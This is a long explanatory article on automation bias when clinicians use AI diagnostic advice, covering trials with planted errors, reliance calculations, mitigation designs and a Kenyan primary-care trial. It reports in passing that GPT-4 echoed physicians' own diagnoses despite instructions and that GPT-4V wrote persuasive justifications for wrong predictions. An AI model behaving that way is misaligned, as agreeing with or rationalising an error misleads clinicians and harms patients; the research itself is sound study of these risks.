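Compared with clinicians' unaided baseline in this study, the biased model lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Explanations are supposed to let clinicians see when a model is wrong, but here they recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance.

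In the fourth experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, if they wished. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three vignettes. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

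The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group given some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group got good advice on half the vignettes. If all of the difference came from the three vignettes with flawed advice, it was about 28 points on those.

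Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations degrade physicians' performance, but their trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI. If the physicians would have scored 80% unaided, the flawed set of recommendations lowered their scores by about 7 points and the error-free set raised them by about 5. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed set did no overall harm, and the whole gap between the groups came from the benefit of the error-free set. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities. The mammogram figures have the same limitation, because they also compare right suggestions with wrong ones. The trial also doesn't show that training is useless, because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group.

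### When the software misses something

All four experiments tested wrong advice, but the woman's doctor has a missing alert. Sánchez describes a small study of missing prompts, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. Their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were incorrect.

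That is a loss of 32 points compared with no AI, a stricter comparison than the mammogram and chatbot experiments used. The researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors, and they tested only ten readers, which is very few. But the result is a reason not to assume that software does no harm when it flags nothing, particularly where a department expects it to catch what a tired doctor might miss.

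### The dispute over the label "automation bias"

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who proposed the four-zone framework, argue that these effects have little to do with automation, because wrong information of any kind misleads clinicians, including information from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues' findings support this well, since wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

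The definition of automation bias also supports the objection, because it requires a cause, inadequate checking, as well as an error. A physician who follows wrong advice may have stopped thinking, or may have thought hard and found the advice plausible. Most of the experiments record only the final answer, so researchers can't distinguish between the two. To show that the software mattered, Qazi and colleagues would have needed a third group that received the same errors from a human colleague.

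Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that researchers use the label too freely, but their point is less reassuring about safety. A badly set alert threshold affects every similar patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad advice affects only the patients that colleagues ask about. Doctors also tend to ask for a colleague's opinion when they are unsure, but a deterioration score appears for every patient, including those the doctor would have assessed correctly alone. Gaube and colleagues tested advice that people had been given, so their comparison with human advice doesn't cover cases where a warning failed to appear.

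### Two measures of reliance

A clinician can go wrong by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice, and an overall accuracy figure mixes the two. Researchers therefore separate the cases in which the clinician and the software disagree and one of them is right. In a helpful disagreement, the clinician starts with a wrong answer and the advice is right. In a harmful one, the clinician starts with a right answer and the advice is wrong. The adoption rate is the share of helpful disagreements in which the clinician switches to the right answer. The resistance rate is the share of harmful disagreements in which the clinician keeps it. Ideally both would be 100%. (The technical names are "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance".)

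Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates with a system called CORA. It searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, then an LLM writes an answer that cites the passages it used. For this test, which the researchers registered in June 2026, the LLM was Meta's Llama-4 Scout. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and made a final choice. This produced 736 decisions:

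| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The first row gives the adoption rate and the second gives the resistance rate. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although a second look at the question might have improved some answers even without CORA. The last two rows, calculated from the published totals, show that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had copied it every time.

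Chanda and colleagues say that this is not automation bias, because physicians with that bias would accept almost everything and have a resistance rate near zero. That is a very strict test. A tendency to accept wrong advice can be serious long before it becomes universal, and these physicians gave up 17 of 48 right answers. But when only the physician or only CORA was right, it was CORA 78% of the time, so a physician with no particular reason to prefer their first answer had good grounds to change it.

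### When advice does more harm than good

These two rates make it possible to calculate when advice does net harm. If there are h helpful disagreements and w harmful ones, physicians who behave as they did with CORA gain and lose the following numbers of right answers:

gained = 0.643 × h

lost = (1 − 0.646) × w = 0.354 × w

At these rates, advice makes physicians less accurate only if harmful disagreements outnumber helpful ones by more than about 1.8 to 1 (w / h = 0.643 / 0.354). With CORA there were 48 harmful and 171 helpful disagreements, a ratio of 0.28 to 1, which is well below that threshold.

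A tool can therefore be somewhat less accurate than the clinician and still do no net harm. Suppose a doctor is right about 800 of 1,000 patients and a tool about 750. The tool is right about 60 patients whom the doctor gets wrong, and the doctor is right about 110 whom the tool gets wrong. After seeing the tool's advice, the doctor would correct about 39 of the 60 wrong answers and change about 39 of the 110 right answers to wrong ones, so the doctor would still be right about roughly 800 patients.

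This calculation shows why experiments with many deliberate errors can't measure the net effect of advice in practice. The errors create harmful disagreements that a working tool might rarely produce. In the invented example below, a doctor who would judge 800 of 1,000 patients correctly without advice follows advice at the CORA rates. The advice is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the doctor's first answer is right.

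| Share of advice that is wrong | Helpful disagreements | Harmful disagreements | Answers corrected | Right answers lost | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 400 | 64 | 142 | 722 |
| 30% | 140 | 240 | 90 | 85 | 805 |
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 116 | 28 | 888 |

The doctor behaves the same way in every row, but the advice clearly does harm in the first and good in the last. Qazi and colleagues' flawed group matched the first row, with errors in half the vignettes, and the 40 test mammograms, with wrong advice on 30%, were close to the second. Jabbour and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. Standard predictions without explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points and biased ones lowered it by 11.3, so a mixture would lower accuracy overall only if more than about a fifth of the predictions were biased.

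In practice the two rates won't stay fixed. Clinicians may check a tool less when it is rarely wrong, and so resist less of its wrong advice. But even if the doctor in the last row resisted none of it, the advice would correct 116 wrong answers and make 80 right answers wrong. The tool's errors may also fall mostly on difficult patients, whom the doctor would have misjudged anyway, and then fewer disagreements would be harmful.

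The figure of 1.8 is uncertain because the resistance rate comes from only 48 decisions. Combining the extremes of the two confidence intervals gives break-even points from about 1.2 to 3.3. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. If losing a right answer does twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the break-even ratio halves to 0.9. A department with a triage tool should therefore do the calculation separately for advice to send someone home and advice to order a scan.

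### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues divided the disagreements by whether the physician thought at least one cited source supported CORA's answer, and the rates differed greatly between the two groups.

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
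| Harmful disagreements per helpful one | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Break-even ratio at these rates | 1.2 | 4.3 |

Physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it when they saw no support for a wrong one, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong answer. They often failed to notice when a source covered the right disease and drug but lacked the fact needed to answer the question.

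They had some reason to be reassured when a source seemed to support CORA's answer. Three physicians rated the sources for 192 questions, and the researchers used the majority view. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one source seemed to support its answer, compared with 65.8% when none did. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 for apparent support and about 0.3 for its absence. Apparent support is therefore only modest evidence that an answer is right, while its absence is a better reason for doubt. The physicians responded well when support was missing but were too easily reassured when a source seemed to fit.

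Even so, advice that appeared to be supported did more good than harm, changing 93 answers from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch. A doctor who asks a chatbot about abdominal pain in a patient taking steroids, and sees a genuine guideline on gastroenteritis beneath the answer, may be less likely to notice that the guideline doesn't mention steroids.

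The citations may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and the 34.8% comes from 23 decisions. They also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the study doesn't show whether a famous source would have been more persuasive.

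### Ignoring good advice

Other clinicians have the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They marked each answer on a scale from 0 to 100, saw an AI recommendation on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The researchers told them the system was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong about 5 of the 24 lesions.

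When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists kept 487 of their 569 right answers (85.6%). But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, although always copying the AI would have given them 79%.

It would have made little sense for a safety policy to aim only at making these dermatologists more sceptical. At their rates, the break-even ratio is about 0.7, compared with 1.8 for the CORA physicians. People who reject most good advice gain little to offset the harm from bad advice, so even a fairly accurate tool can leave them no better off.

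The scoring somewhat understates how much the AI influenced the dermatologists. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or at most 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after the AI warned of cancer had taken the advice seriously but still counted as wrong. The AI also gave only a position on a scale, without reasons, whereas CORA's users could read the evidence. These differences may explain much of the gap between the 10% and 64% adoption rates, and they are a reason not to apply either rate to a nurse using triage software.

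### Saying one thing and doing another

Nurses are the most common users of triage advice, but few of these experiments include them. Choudhury and colleagues recruited 59 self-described registered nurses and 9 self-described physicians through a paid survey panel in August and September 2025. Each participant assessed 21 short cases that came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. In 11 cases, the AI advice was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right.

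Participants rated the wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than the right ones on a seven-point scale, so on average they noticed some difference. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the right ones (112 of 680), or 13% without the unanswered cases that were counted as rejections. They accepted right recommendations only about 1.7 times as often as wrong ones, so a nurse's acceptance in this study was weak evidence that the advice was right.

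A hospital that surveys its staff and finds healthy scepticism about a tool shouldn't assume that they reject its mistakes. A nurse may doubt a recommendation and still accept it because she has nothing better to suggest, or because the form offers only "accept" and "reject". Participants in this pilot study didn't record their own answer first, so we can't calculate their adoption and resistance rates or tell how many would have been wrong unaided. The researchers also couldn't check participants' qualifications. Choosing to accept or reject advice resembles what a nurse does with a triage level on a screen, but a nurse at work could also ask the patient another question.

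### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience seems to help clinicians notice wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. Goddard's review of earlier studies found that people with little experience of a task were more likely to follow wrong advice, though in some studies they also gained the most from the software.

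In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians real children's records, some with software that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, none of the trainees' decisions were right, compared with 67% of fully trained clinicians' decisions. But each clinician saw only two cases with the software. The trained clinicians also did slightly better when it was wrong than when it was right (56%), which suggests that chance or the choice of cases strongly affected the results. Their confidence was high in both situations.

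Clinicians who are better at resisting wrong advice may not be better at telling which advice is wrong. The more experienced dermatologists were slightly more likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong, but also slightly more likely to ignore right advice. Those with more than five years' experience gained no more from the AI than those with less. Experience may therefore make doctors trust themselves more in general, which helps when the tool is poor but means they miss some of the benefit of a good one.

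In the pilot, which mostly involved nurses, participants with more than ten years' experience showed a larger gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations. This is some evidence that they were better at telling the two apart. The researchers treat it as a hypothesis for further study because they examined many possible interactions in a small sample.

Experience with a particular tool may have the opposite effect from experience with patients. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* notes that familiarity with technology can desensitise clinicians and lead them to doubt their own instincts. A nurse who has used the same triage software for ten years has plenty of both, and none of these experiments shows which would matter more when the software gives wrong advice about a patient.

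## Whether timing, display and training help

Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice, so researchers have tried changing when clinicians see the advice, what appears beside it, who is accountable for the result and how clinicians train. Several of these changes have raised average scores. But to remedy automation bias, a change has to help clinicians reject wrong advice without making them reject correct advice too. Few of the trials measured that, and all of them used written cases or images instead of patients in a clinic.

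### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Forming a judgement before seeing the software's answer should stop clinicians from anchoring on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of this order with 70 American physicians in December 2024 and January 2025. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes, the same ones that Goh and colleagues had used when they found no clear benefit from GPT-4. This time GPT-4 had detailed instructions to analyse the case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's and criticise both.

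One group pasted the case into the AI and read its analysis before answering. The other group first wrote a full answer using ordinary resources, pasted that answer into the AI along with the case, and then kept or revised it.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
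| AI alone | 87% |

The 90% in the paper's abstract is the AI's median score. The 75% is the second group's score before they saw the AI's answers. There was no separate control group, so part of that group's gain may come from looking at the case a second time. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). For the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

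The trial doesn't show whether committing to an answer first reduced anchoring. Everett and colleagues suspected that physicians anchored on the AI's answers but did not measure whether they did. They also did not plant errors in the AI's answers, and because the AI usually did better than the physicians, anchoring on its answers would usually have helped.

Suppose physicians working alone would get 75 of 100 cases right and an AI would get 90. In 20 cases the AI is right and the physicians are wrong, and in 5 the reverse is true. Physicians who always copy the AI would get 90 right. Physicians who make their own judgment first, then switch to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases and 1 of the 5, would get only 86 right, even though they reject far more of the AI's wrong answers.

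Committing first didn't give complete protection. After the second group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

The trial did find anchoring in GPT-4's answers. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's list in 48% of the 29 analyses it wrote after receiving a physician's answer, compared with 3% of the 29 it wrote without one. This happened even though GPT-4 had explicit instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer.

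If a doctor types "probably gastroenteritis, do you agree?" and the chatbot agrees, its agreement may add very little evidence. It is better to start a new conversation, give the chatbot the facts without the diagnosis, and compare the two answers afterwards.

A larger experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports that 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs. Each participant saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two or three of them. Some participants judged first and then saw the AI's answer, while the others saw it first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both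 orders.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, whose only right answers were on images that the AI got right. Showing the AI's answer first raised their share by 8.4 points among the public, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians who received LLM explanations. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, so a 19-point rise amounts to three or four people. The researchers call their findings "clear evidence" for having the clinician judge first, which is too strong. Judging first remains a reasonable precaution, but neither experiment shows that it prevents many errors.

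### Explaining the recommendation

Jabbour and colleagues' explanations did little to offset a biased model, and a citation that seemed to fit made physicians in Chanda's study more likely to accept a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues compared four displays: the AI's prediction alone, a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, and a written explanation from an LLM. These are the changes in the public's accuracy, in percentage points:

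| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published version. The LLM explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, they raise average accuracy unless the AI is wrong more than about 42% of the time. In this experiment, they had the best average result but also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong.

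The explanations were a poor check because one model classified the image and a second, GPT-4V, then wrote a justification for whatever the first had predicted. GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't there, but it interpreted ambiguous ones to fit the prediction. When the first model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. A layperson couldn't tell that an unusual harmless mole may also have mismatched halves.

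The physicians gained most from the prediction alone, which raised the share of cases in which they ranked the right disease first by 25.8 points. The gain with the LLM explanation was 17.7 points, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "were not tripped up" by wrong advice.

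Wrong advice could hardly have lowered the physicians' accuracy much on this task, because without AI they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. Medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more, which is better evidence that expertise helps. The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. With its help they put the right disease first 33% of the time, while the AI was right on about 79% of the images.

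LLM explanations did help physicians judge how sure to be. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. That could be useful because a doctor who can tell when they might be wrong may ask a colleague or order a test.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, got a more encouraging result. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with text and scans. Some worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

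| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses, each with reasons | 65% for the first listed | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with the step-by-step format than with the single diagnosis, but GPT-4 itself got one more case right in the step-by-step format. If the radiologists had copied its answer every time, the better advice alone would account for 5 of those points. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* also reports that the list of five diagnoses increased the risk of following wrong suggestions, although doctors routinely use such lists.

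These radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, so they could probably check each step against what they knew. The primary care physicians in the skin study were working outside their expertise, and the public had almost no knowledge to check an explanation against. Explanations therefore seem most useful to readers who know enough to check them, and those readers need the help least. A triage nurse may get more from a short list of the answers that raised the urgency than from a paragraph justifying it.

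### Warning lights from other models

A warning can instead come from outside the system that gave the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), whose earlier trial gave flawed advice to AI-trained physicians, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

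According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the colour of the light. An average below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy produced red, 100% produced green and anything between produced orange. If the benchmark were 90%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% would average about 92% and give orange, even though one rating was well below the benchmark.

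Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All the participants had at least 10 hours of training in LLMs, so the warnings seem to have added something that training had not. If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, scores on those rose by about 15 points. The overall score doesn't show whether the lights also discouraged physicians from following good advice. It is also unclear which cue helped, because the physicians saw both together.

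The lights probably worked better in this test than they would in real use. The researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, so a model could detect them by how they differed from the answer it would have given. In a clinic, the errors would be ChatGPT's own. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, and a model that has made a mistake may well make it again when rating the answer.

Other companies' models can share the mistake too, because they are trained on much of the same text. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each of three raters misses 30 of the errors. A green light appears only if all three raters pass the recommendation. For simplicity, assume 600 of the 900 right recommendations get a green light whether or not the raters share mistakes.

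| | Raters' mistakes are independent | Raters share 20 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that each rater misses | 30 | 30 |
| Errors with a green light | About 3 | About 20 |
| Right recommendations with a green light | 600 | 600 |
| Chance that a green-lit recommendation is wrong | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The raters perform equally well in both columns when tested individually, but a green light is about six times as likely to be wrong in the second column. A hospital could discover this only by testing the combined signal on the tool's real errors.

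Adding more raters cannot supply a fact that all of them lack. If the case omits the 61-year-old woman's steroids, three models can all rate "stomach bug" as consistent with the information provided, and a green light could make her doctor less likely to ask about tablets. Clinics in Kenya have already used traffic-light alerts with real patients, whose information is often incomplete.

### Dividing responsibility between clinician and AI

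*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether the division of responsibility affects diagnosis with AI. The experiment involved 96 licensed physicians on a Chinese online platform between December 2025 and January 2026. Each physician diagnosed 10 cases adapted from the national licensing examination, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own diagnosis if it differed.

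The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24. One group had no special instructions about responsibility, one had full responsibility, and one shared it equally with the AI's developers. In the fourth, "dynamic" group, physicians saw reminders about responsibility when they and GPT-5.2 disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
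|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Full | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4 points |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference to their accuracy. This casts some doubt on laws and professional codes that try to keep patients safe by holding clinicians responsible, although the experiment was online and physicians faced no risk of a lawsuit. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, but the 9.6-point fall could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the 12.5-point gain in the dynamic group (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

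Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less careful, while the reminders prompted them to check. But they didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt, and one result is hard to reconcile with their explanation. The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their answers at about the same rates, which were higher than in the other two groups, yet the equal group had the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group the highest. The paper doesn't give GPT-5.2's own accuracy on the ten cases, which would help to show whether the equal group was following bad advice or making poor changes to its answers.

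A reminder at the point of disagreement is still an attractive design, because it interrupts the clinician only when there is something to resolve. Like the traffic light, it doesn't catch errors that the physician and GPT-5.2 share, because the software moved on to the next case when they agreed. Liu and Wu also warn that clinicians may come to ignore the reminders, which ten cases in one sitting can't test.

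### Training and forced reflection

General education about AI has had weak results so far. In the earlier trial by Qazi's team, physicians with 20 hours of it still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then practiced by ranking the possible diagnoses for a case, consulting a chatbot and ranking them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

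Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They seem to have known that it had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved. The exercise used one case and had no group that skipped the lecture, so it can't show whether the teaching protected anyone. Hayden and colleagues suggest following such practice with a discussion led by a teacher. The teacher could at least show the 26 students where they went wrong.

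Practice with planted errors would go further. The argument for it is that clinicians rarely see a good tool make mistakes. Qazi and colleagues planted errors to test physicians rather than teach them, so their trials don't show whether such practice works.

Suppose a nurse sees 20 recommendations a day and one in 200 is wrong. On average, she sees one error every ten working days, and she may never find out that the recommendation was wrong. An hour of practice with ten planted errors would show her as many as about five months of work, with an immediate explanation of each. It might also make her too suspicious, because the session has to contain a much higher proportion of errors than her real work. A trial should therefore test her afterwards on recommendations with a realistic error rate, and record how much good advice she rejects as well as how much bad advice she catches.

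Forced reflection makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. Everett and colleagues cite *To trust or to think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance on AI. Among the trials with physicians, Liu and Wu's reminders come closest to this, but they combined a pause with a message about responsibility. To find out whether the pause alone is enough, a hospital would have to compare the reminder with a neutral question, such as "What finding would make this advice wrong?"

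### What each remedy costs in time

Only Everett and colleagues reported a direct comparison of time per case. The other figures below are training requirements and rough estimates based on what people have to do for each remedy.

| Remedy | Likely extra time |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | About 1 minute a case, or 1.5 minutes for those who followed the instructions |
| Step-by-step explanation | About 125 more words to read, or half a minute |
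| Traffic light | A glance, plus any checking it prompts |
| Reminder about responsibility | A few seconds at each disagreement, plus any checking |
| Training in AI | 10 to 20 hours, once |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician judged first and 631 when the AI's answer came first, a difference of 57 seconds that could be chance. Excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds. For a nurse who takes 40 calls in a shift, that would mean between 38 and 61 extra minutes. A 20-hour course takes as long as 57 extra seconds on about 1,260 cases, so a course that works would take fairly little time for a clinician who will use the tool for years.

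Judging first could be much quicker in triage than it was in the trial. The physicians had to write down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. A nurse would only have to choose an urgency level before the software showed its own.

Warning lights may take more time than they seem to, because clinicians also have to check the false alarms. If 200 of every 1,000 recommendations are right but get a red light, and each takes two minutes to check, the department spends 400 minutes confirming good advice, an average of 24 seconds per patient across all 1,000 patients.

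## What has happened in working clinics and hospitals

Unlike the physicians in Qazi's second trial, clinicians in Kenya have seen traffic-light alerts during ordinary consultations, where the errors come from the software itself and the clinician still has to treat the patient.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to an LLM each time the officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The LLM returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones or red for serious ones. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they can ignore its advice.

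*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult, which used the LLM GPT-4o, at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. They phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with the same symptoms, unplanned hospital care, a missed diagnosis and death.

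Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. But adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it. The confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have prevented a useful number of failures or none.

The trial was too small to settle this. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but their adjusted estimate amounts to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take roughly 32,000 patients, using the standard formula and the trial's own allowance for clustering. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. Reviewers attributed none of them to the software, but the trial could easily have missed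 a rare harm.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, while the adjusted odds were lower. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. In this invented example, AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics but appears to raise it overall:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
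| Clinic B, healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

Most of the patients treated with AI attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjustment corrects for this by mostly comparing patients within the same clinic.

The Kenyan groups were uneven in this way because the researchers randomised officers, and there were only about six per clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the other group, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. This imbalance is a likely reason for the discrepancy, although the model also adjusted for differences between officers. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but each estimate was very imprecise.

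The adjusted figure is the better guide to how the tool affects a patient at a particular clinic, but it doesn't establish a benefit.

### Better notes without clearly better recoveries

AI Consult had a clearer effect on the records. Physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the management of high blood pressure.

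An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

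The study also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Those figures imply that, without AI, about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error and 55% had a treatment error. Yet only about 4% of patients said they weren't better. Most of what the reviewers counted as errors can't have made much difference to how patients felt soon afterwards, which helps explain why a tool could prevent many errors without measurably improving recovery. Some errors, such as untreated high blood pressure, would take years to do harm, and neither study followed patients that long.

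All but one of the earlier study's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The trial was more independent, though two of its authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. In the trial, the LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient, and a typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

### How officers responded to 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 of the LLM's red alerts and what the officers did about them.

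| Panel's rating of the LLM's advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

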